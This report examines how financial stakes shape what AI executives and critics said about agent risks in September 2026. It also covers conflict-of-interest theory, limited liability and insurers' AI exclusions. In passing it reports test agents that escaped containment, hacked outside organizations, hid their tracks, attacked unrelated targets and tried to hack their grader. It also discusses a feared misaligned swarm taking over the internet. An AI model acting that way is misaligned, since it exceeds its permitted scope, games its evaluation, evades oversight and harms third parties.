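# How financial stakes shape what AI developers and outside critics say about the risks of AI agents

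## Who judges the risks of AI agents, and how they disagreed in September 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or acting on other systems, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to repair a faulty program may work for hours, reading the code, writing a fix, running the tests, looking up an error message and trying again, without a person approving each step. The strongest agents run on models from a few frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

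AI developers earn money from agents and also publish some of the gravest warnings about them. Chip makers, employees, academics, investors and politicians judge the same systems and reach different conclusions. Much of what the public knows about the dangers therefore comes from people who stand to gain or lose money depending on how AI fares, and it is hard to say how much that should count against them. This question became pressing in September 2026 because the heads of the largest AI companies publicly contradicted one another, within days, about whether to slow down.

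### The kinds of risk in dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to outside investigations summarized in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three organizations during tests, and in early August Meta described a similar case, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In all these cases people had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. The incidents are real security failures, but they do not show how often agents with safeguards in place would do the same.

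Misuse is a separate risk, in which the agent does what its user wants but the user intends harm. In 2025 Anthropic said that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked users whose research could have led to biological weapons.

The largest claimed risk is loss of control, meaning that future systems could permanently escape human oversight, seize critical infrastructure and kill millions of people, or everyone. These forecasts usually involve recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, faster than people can follow. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that he gives the scenario some credence but is very uncertain whether such a self-improvement loop is feasible.

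A person can accept one of these risks and reject another. The analysts ABC News interviewed all agreed that AI could do substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about loss of control. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought human extinction got more attention than its likelihood warranted. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology feared that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2020, is skeptical about extinction but worried about autonomous weapons. She believes that AI companies stoke fears of extinction to avoid talking about such present harms. Jobs are a separate dispute, with different sides.

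### The speakers

In this report, an insider is someone who works for, runs or owns part of a company that builds or supplies AI systems. The most visible insiders are the heads of the frontier developers. Their suppliers sell them chips and rent them computing power. Nvidia dominates chip sales, while Microsoft is one of the largest providers of computing power and also builds its own AI products.

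Staff are insiders too, but they do not always speak for their employers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there and backed Coxon.

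Commentators with no role in an AI company include two groups who agree on little. Outside skeptics think the catastrophic risks, the capabilities or both are overstated. Das is one, at least about extinction. Outside alarm-raisers, whom critics call "doomers", think catastrophe is likely. Some of the analysts in the ABC News article come close to this view, since they think disaster is likely if the industry fails to impose adequate safeguards. The fear is older than the industry. Alan Turing predicted in 1951, when there were no AI companies to promote, that AI would eventually take control from humans.

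Critics who work outside AI laboratories may still have a financial stake in the industry. For example, Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, attacked the September warnings, and an investor can make money from a fall in AI shares as well as from a rise. Elected politicians have no product to sell, but they still have to think about voters, donors and economic growth.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

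On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and gave two reasons (Amodei, 2026).

One was the speed of AI progress, which Amodei said had increased drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. He said this recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

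The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei stressed that the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a common command. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was assuming that capabilities would keep climbing at the current rate and that safeguards would not catch up, conditions that several news summaries left out.

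Amodei then proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way of such agreements.
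3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown rather than a halt. He wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argued that people can learn this from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also argued that the slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. This matters for judging his motives, because it makes the proposal much less of a sacrifice than its title suggests.

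Within hours, Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with his call to slow down. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk also repeated his old view that advanced AI is a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that pacing had been a primary topic inside his company for weeks and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman added that weekend that development should be slower than it could be, but should not stop. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's essay pointed to the right path.

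Jensen Huang disagreed. He runs Nvidia, whose chips power most advanced models. On September 14, President Donald Trump phoned while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", which Scribner takes to mean the recent warnings of catastrophe in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). Trump also suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the push to slow down. Huang said that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

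Huang's remarks that day were more careful than the president's. He praised Coxon's courage and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He also said a developer should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control, but he dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science".

The next day Amodei and Huang appeared in turn at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Amodei compared his industry to carmakers, saying that when a competitor's brakes fail, a company should look at its own record first. Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted no new laws or regulations. According to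 the fullest account of his reasoning, the Korean article *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026), Huang said that safety comes first but is an engineering problem that companies can solve without slowing down. He said that good test environments can manage the risk, and that a company should not release a product if it cannot establish that it is safe.

The two men were closer than the headlines implied, since neither wanted to stop and both would hold back an unsafe product. They differed over when the danger begins. Huang's safeguard applies at release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and one of the models behind them had not been released, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack. Huang could answer that a leaking test environment is the sort of fault engineers know how to fix. The main question is whether they can fix it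 quickly enough while the models inside it keep getting stronger, and neither executive resolved that in his stage remarks.

Huang's position then hardened. In a CBS interview on September 18, he called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can" and put the risk that it would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Trump moved a little the other way. On September 29 he gathered Amodei, Huang, Musk and other executives at the White House, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,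 Part 2*, still counted the accord as support for outside evaluators. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, a position not far from the White House's.

### Why the money does not settle it

On September 14, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending on AI. Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, and the fall erased about $34 billion for every trillion dollars of its value. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors of a possible market of $30 trillion.

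"Follow the money" easily explains Huang's position. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster, and Huang, its chief executive, told them to build faster. Amodei's position is harder to explain this way. Anthropic also sells more when its models improve quickly, yet he publicly warned that such models might overrun the internet, which is an odd thing to tell future shareholders.

A more refined version of the theory can account for this. Karpf, an outside critic, argues that Anthropic was winning the race and that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, for instance by requiring rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. A leader may well like a rule that slows everyone. But then the companies behind it should have objected, and Altman endorsed the plan the same day, even though Karpf himself says Anthropic was beating Altman's company, OpenAI. One could revise the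 theory again to say that OpenAI wanted time to catch up, or that agreeing on social media committed it to nothing, and either may be true. By then, though, the theory would fit a call to speed up, a call to slow down and a rival's agreement with both, and nobody could have used it on September 11 to predict which executive would say what.

The financial stakes were real, but their size alone was not enough to predict what developers and critics said about the risks. It also helps to ask at what point a stake influences what someone says.

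A financial stake can change what a speaker says. An executive may publish an estimate of the danger that differs from their private one because it is better for business. In September, this suspicion fell on both people who warned of the risks and people who dismissed them. Burry and others alleged that the warnings were hype ahead of share sales, while Scribner ended an account of Huang's dismissals by noting how much Nvidia depends on AI's success.

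A financial stake can also change what a speaker believes, without any dishonesty. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes everything he says, but that commercial ambition has distorted his good intentions. Huang may be just as sincere about his estimate of zero. Because such speakers aren't lying, any error will show up only when someone checks their beliefs against the facts.

People with a financial stake in AI agents often have better information about them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early data on later ones months ahead. A professor or a senator has to wait for the release or a published report. Discounting insiders because they are paid therefore also means discounting the only people who have watched the newest agents at work.

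## What a financial stake is, and when it makes a speaker careful

A financial stake is anything that makes a speaker richer or poorer depending on how AI fares or what others believe about it. In medicine and law, a stake is a reason to be wary of someone's judgement. There is also an old argument that a stake is a reason to trust it, because the person will suffer if the judgement is wrong. Both reasons can apply to AI executives, who would lose money from some mistakes about risk and profit from others.

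### Conflict of interest

The standard definition comes from a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine on doctors and researchers who take money from drug companies. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is what the profession exists to serve, such as a patient's health or honest research. The secondary interest is usually money, but it can also be promotion, recognition or loyalty to friends. The report's committee did not think money corrupts people more than these do. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure.

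A conflict of interest is therefore a fact about someone's situation. A surgeon who owns shares in a company that makes implants has one even if every implant she recommends is the right choice. The conflict does not show that she knowingly gives false advice, which would be dishonesty, or that her advice leans toward implants, which would be bias. She could be biased without knowing it. The committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions and that people may not notice the influence.

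Researchers can sometimes show that a group of studies is biased as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. This justifies caution about all the funded studies, but readers can't tell from it which ones are wrong. Of the 2024 papers on language AI that Bosten and Kleinberg examined, more than a third had at least one author with a company affiliation, so an academic paper about language models is not always independent of the industry.

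People accused of a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their decisions instead. The committee replied that outsiders usually cannot tell what someone's motives were, and that even experts may be unable to judge a decision until the damage has happened. This is a serious problem with catastrophic risks, because waiting for the outcome could mean discovering a mistake too late to prevent the catastrophe. Huang, for example, put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

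The medical definition does not fit company executives perfectly. A doctor's first duty is to the patient, but the head of an ordinary company works for its shareholders, so profit is not obviously a secondary interest. The concern remains because the public relies on what executives say about risk. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, is a special case. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity. The Institute of Medicine would call this a conflict of obligation, in which two duties both have a claim to come first.

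Anthropic also has a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of its board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. This may make the board's oversight more independent, but the executives who make the company's public statements still have a conflict of interest.

### Skin in the game

Having skin in the game means bearing the losses as well as the gains from one's own judgement. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. Their favorite example is Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, which required a builder to be put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the foundations than the buyer or an inspector does, and can save money where nobody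 will look. The threat of punishment gave the builder a reason to use that knowledge for the buyer's benefit.

Taleb and Sandis expect such exposure to deter people who would knowingly hide a risk, and to gradually remove people who misjudge risks in good faith, as reckless drivers eventually crash and bad investors run out of money. They advise listeners to ask forecasters what they have in their portfolios rather than what they think. A damaged reputation also counts as skin in the game if others can trace the mistake to the person who made it.

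The trouble starts when someone shares in the gains but not in the losses. Taleb and Sandis model a manager who receives a share of the profit in every good period until the first bad one, when the payments stop. If *F* is the chance of a good period, the manager can expect about *F*/(1 − *F*) good periods, and so expects to earn

share of profit × average profit in a good period × *F*/(1 − *F*).

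The size of the final loss does not appear in this formula. The manager can expect 9 good periods if *F* is 0.9, and 99 if it is 0.99. The manager can therefore expect to earn more by replacing frequent small losses with a rare and enormous one, even if this leaves the investors worse off overall. When *F* is 0.99, about nine in ten managers who do this will get through ten periods without a loss, so a clean record is weak evidence that no disaster is coming.

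Taleb and Sandis consider skin in the game necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest too much in their own companies and then take more risk because of it. An AI founder who keeps all their shares out of conviction could make the same mistake, so the shares would be good evidence that the founder is sincere but poor evidence that their judgement is sound.

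Whether a stake makes someone more trustworthy depends on which outcomes would hurt them. Suppose a pilot and a ticket seller both tell a passenger that a flight is safe. The pilot will be on board and may die if this is wrong, and so has a stake in the risk itself. The seller works on commission and loses money if the passenger is frightened away, but not if the plane crashes, so her stake is in what the passenger believes about the risk.

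AI executives are in both positions. They have a strong reason to care about extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Still, an executive who expects rivals to build the dangerous system anyway may think that holding back would not save anyone. But the victims of a smaller disaster would mostly be other people. The botnet that Amodei warned about could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and people and businesses with no share in the profits from AI would bear much of that loss.

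### What each stake rewards

A stake in AI can reward low risk, low perceived risk or high perceived capability. The table shows how this works for six common stakes.

| Stake | Low actual risk | Low perceived risk | High perceived capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Yes, for failures that customers notice | Yes | Yes |
| Shares | Mainly for people who hold them for years | Yes | Yes |
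| Fixed computing commitments | Only if accidents would reduce sales | Yes | Yes |
| Legal liability | Yes, up to what the company can lose | Only if it prevents claims | No |
| Rank among rivals | Only if safety helps to win customers | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier's sales | Only if accidents would reduce orders | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, over seven times the rate at the end of 2025 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Customers notice when an agent deletes their files or leaks their data, so a developer that wants to keep its customers has to prevent such failures. Customers cannot observe a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that has not happened yet, so the effect of such a danger on revenue depends on what they believe about it.

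Share prices also depend on beliefs, especially about the distant future. In September Anthropic was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and its October filing allows some existing shareholders to sell as well. Those who sell in the offering gain from what buyers believe that day, while those who keep their shares for ten years also bear the consequences of later accidents. So it helps to know when a speaker plans to sell as well as how much they own. Warnings do not necessarily hurt the price. The analyst Gil Luria told CNBC that investors might not mind the calls for a slowdown, since the companies were not offering to stop training models or to stop using more computing power.

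Fixed computing commitments add to the pressure on a developer to keep growing, because it has to pay for the capacity whether or not it has enough customers. Anthropic took on $517 billion of these commitments in 11 months, according to a report in The Information that Randall cites. That is about eight years of revenue at July's rate. Anything that frightens customers away makes the bills harder to pay. A slowdown in building stronger models would not necessarily make them harder to pay, since Anthropic could use the same computers to run its existing models for customers.

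Legal liability is the stake closest to the pilot's, because the company pays when somebody gets hurt. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. Its insurance also did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In both cases, the company itself bears some of the cost of harm.

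A developer's stake in its rank among rivals usually discourages caution. Anthropic warned investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This problem is worst for a developer that does the extra testing alone, so an executive can sincerely want a rule that slows every developer down and still refuse to slow down before the others do.

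Competing AI developers also have some interest in one another's safety. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its own business, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). That gives a developer a commercial reason to press other companies for real safety, not just the appearance of it.

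A supplier such as Nvidia earns money when developers buy chips, and loses little from a later accident unless they buy fewer. But suppliers have begun to finance their customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes Nvidia as backing large debts for OpenAI, which in return buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI could not repay the debts, Nvidia could lose money as well as a customer. Nvidia already held shares in Anthropic, and in September it was in preliminary talks to invest up to $10 billion more in the company's share offering. So Huang was publicly arguing with the head of a company that Nvidia partly owned.

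### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Shareholders normally have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its debts. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims or the public bear the rest.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the incentives of people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Someone with $30,000 has no more to lose from a bill of $100,000 than from one of $30,000, and will take the same precautions against both. Shavell's example of a company in this position was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

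Suppose that an AI project earns 10 with probability 0.99 and causes harm of 5,000 with probability 0.01, and that the firm has only 100 to lose. The expected results are:

- For the firm: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = **+8.9**
- For society, including the firm: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = **−40.1**

The difference of 49 is the expected harm that the firm will never pay for, which is why the project is a good investment for its owners even though it is a terrible one for society as a whole.

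With these payoffs, the firm gains from going ahead if the chance of disaster is below about 9.1 per cent, while society gains only if it is below about 0.2 per cent. An executive could sincerely and correctly announce a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and the firm would still make money, on average, by continuing. A company's decision to carry on therefore doesn't prove that its warning was insincere.

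The firm will also spend too little on safety. In Shavell's model, society is best off with the level of care *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *L* is the harm it would do. A firm that cares only about its average result, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. For example, suppose a safety measure costs 2 and halves the chance of disaster to 0.005. It would improve society's expected result from −40.1 to −17.05 but reduce the firm's from 8.9 to 7.45, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it.

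These calculations assume strict liability, under which the firm is liable for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to take care. Shavell showed that some firms will then take proper care even though they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. This works only if a court can decide what proper care is, which is difficult when the technology is new and changes every few months.

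Frontier developers have much more to lose than the firm in the example. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026, and its shareholders could lose all of that if an accident destroyed the company, which is a strong reason to be careful about most accidents. The judgment-proof problem matters for the largest disasters, where the harm could exceed even that sum, or where AI kills everyone and nobody is left to sue. Any surviving victims could not collect the full $965 billion, because much of a company's market value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster would destroy.

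One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance, both of which Shavell (2005) later examined. Without such a requirement, a firm may buy too little insurance. A firm with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay. Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can check their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, insured firms may become less careful.

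### How insurers have treated AI

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk in either direction. If they charge too little, they pay out more in claims than they receive, and if they charge too much or refuse cover, they lose customers. This makes them useful to listen to in a debate where many speakers profit from only one answer. But an insurer loses only one premium by turning away a safe customer, while accepting a dangerous one may lead to claims many times as large. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk therefore has good reason to refuse it, so a refusal does not prove that the risk is high.

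Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so an ordinary liability policy might pay for a loss caused by AI because it did not exclude such losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick describes a move toward policies that state explicitly whether they cover AI, more often excluding it than including it.

AI developers had already found insurance hard to get in 2025. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Carrier Management (2025). One source said the real figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what the company might owe in lawsuits. By comparison, OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle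 claims.

The same year, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policies for American insurers, followed with three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). ISO's definition of generative AI covers machine-learning models that can create content or responses, including code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It would therefore include most of today's AI agents.

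Insurers quickly prepared to use such exclusions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes a study by the data company Insuraviews of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January 1 and April 21, 2026. The study found that 38 per cent of the forms were exclusions, with AI the leading subject. About 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a loss is too large for ordinary cover.

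The filings are weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests. Seven insurers made over 60 per cent of the AI filings, which Insuraviews attributed partly to the influence of ISO's standard wording, so a large number of the filings do not reflect separate judgements of the risk. Insurers also file forms to keep their options open and may never use them. In July a Verisk executive who had helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most insurance brokers' clients had not checked whether they still had cover.

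The lawsuits behind this trend have mostly concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and misleading statements to investors, not agents escaping human control. Carrier Management cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137 per cent from 2024 to 2025. An insurer can exclude AI from coverage because of these lawsuits without having any view on whether agents will take over the internet.

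Cyber insurers face that question more directly, and they have been more willing to keep AI in their policies. In August 2026, after the agent attacks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE said it treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks and still covers conventional cyber incidents triggered by AI.

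Agents can also cause losses in ways that do not look like a conventional attack. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose confidential data. There would be no outside hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access, so a policy written for break-ins might not pay. Some insurers were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that work as designed. Others worried about a single AI model causing losses at many organizations at once. Insurance depends on most customers not making claims at the same time, so simultaneous losses would be dangerous for an insurer even if each one were small.

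Some companies sell cover for AI risks instead. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL offer policies for problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. In October 2026 the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring could solve the problem Shavell identified, because an insurer that sees what the agents do can reward careful customers. These companies also have a stake, since they sell more when businesses are worried about AI, but unlike a commentator who profits from fear, they have to pay claims if they underestimate the danger.

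Even an insurer that covers AI pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that costs ten times that limit from one that costs a thousand times as much. Anthropic told investors in October that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. The company would bear any liability above the insured amount until its assets ran out, and victims would bear the rest.

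## Whether warnings of danger are marketing or lobbying

Some critics argue that AI companies' warnings are good publicity even when they look bad, as with Anthropic's statement that a disaster could exceed insurers' capacity. Others think such warnings help the companies obtain laws that hold back their rivals. These accusations are separate because marketing is aimed at customers, recruits and investors, so it can succeed without the new laws that lobbying for restrictions requires.

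### Danger as an advertisement

Critics who call warnings of danger marketing argue that a dangerous AI must be powerful, since one that could take over the internet would have to be extraordinarily capable. They assume that power attracts customers, recruits and investors, and conclude that a developer can profit by describing its own product as a threat.

The day after Amodei's September essay, Michael Burry argued on X that warnings of danger are marketing. Share sales "need hype & puffery", he wrote, and telling people that a product is so awesome it could become dangerous is an example of both. In the same post, reproduced in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026), he also called the talk of slowing down a cover for growth that was already slowing. That claim fits Anthropic badly, because its revenue was rising fast. Burry added that large language models are not AI,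 so there was nothing to slow down. But agents running on such models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, whether or not they count as AI. His point about share sales does not depend on either claim.

Burry has a stake too. The Miami Herald reported that he disclosed a bet against the memory-chip maker Micron on July 1. In September, talk of a slowdown pushed Nvidia's shares down. If Burry still held bets against chip makers then, he was mocking an idea that could make him money, so his stake does not easily explain his argument.

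The premise that danger implies power holds better for some dangers than others. An agent that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker or a defender, so a warning about its misuse also describes a skill worth buying. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026, proved that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence", a claim that could also serve as advertising. Warnings about loss of control are less useful for sales, because a customer who wants a program repaired does not want an agent that attacks unrelated targets and tries to hack its own grading, as the Hugging Face agents did. Those agents were OpenAI's, so Amodei's account of them might have helped Anthropic, but Anthropic had reported break-ins by its own models the same summer.

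It is also unclear whether warnings attract recruits. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) includes Jensen Huang among those critics. Huang called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex". He also complained that they make it harder for the industry to hire people, which, if true, would make the warnings poor marketing to recruits.

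Amodei replied on Bloomberg that he discusses remedies, such as tax policy, in every interview, and that people mistake his warnings for a stunt because they see three-second clips on social media. In the policy essay he wrote that he warns about jobs so that governments and companies can prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom". Both replies concern unemployment, not catastrophe, and anyone accused of marketing would deny it. The remedies are better evidence against the charge than the denial, because a company can advertise without proposing a tax policy. They are stronger evidence if the company works to get them adopted.

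Some warnings are older than the companies they supposedly promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk also warned about AI for years before he started xAI in 2023. Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said that he did not expect everyone to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. If OpenAI had been using fear to sell its products, his warnings should have become stronger once it had products to sell. This suggests that Altman did not invent the fear for OpenAI's benefit, though business may still have influenced when he voiced it.

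The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. All three companies sell AI, so if fear helped sell it, they would have had a reason to encourage that fear. One reasonable reply is that they already had profitable businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to fund years of research. But then the claim that warnings are marketing applies only to a few companies, not to the whole industry.

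Warnings also create political problems for the developers who issue them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators. A leaked draft of a presidential order the next month attributed state AI laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Warnings can also turn public opinion against the industry. Amodei thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for economic anxiety about AI. His own forecasts of job losses may have increased that anxiety.

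### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described one way companies can benefit from rules that others support for moral reasons. His example was laws in parts of the United States that banned selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The two groups did not have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

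The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so he had his own reason to oppose regulation. Burry made a similar point in September 2026, writing that competition was "coming up fast" and that slowing down benefits incumbents. Scott (2026), in *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic*, adds that leading companies in other technologies have supported rules that, intentionally or not, raised barriers to smaller rivals.

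A rule can burden small companies more than large ones even if it treats every company alike. Suppose each developer must pay $10 million a year for safety audits. That is about 0.015 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $65 billion, but 10 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A computing threshold would still apply to a challenger that trains a very large model before it earns much. A limit on the pace of development could protect whichever company was ahead, even if small companies were exempt.

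Yandle's theory does not require anyone to be insincere, and the same executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger. The theory also leaves open whether a law is good. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from mandatory testing does not show whether testing would prevent a disaster, just as the bootleggers' profits from Sunday closing do not show whether it reduced drunkenness.

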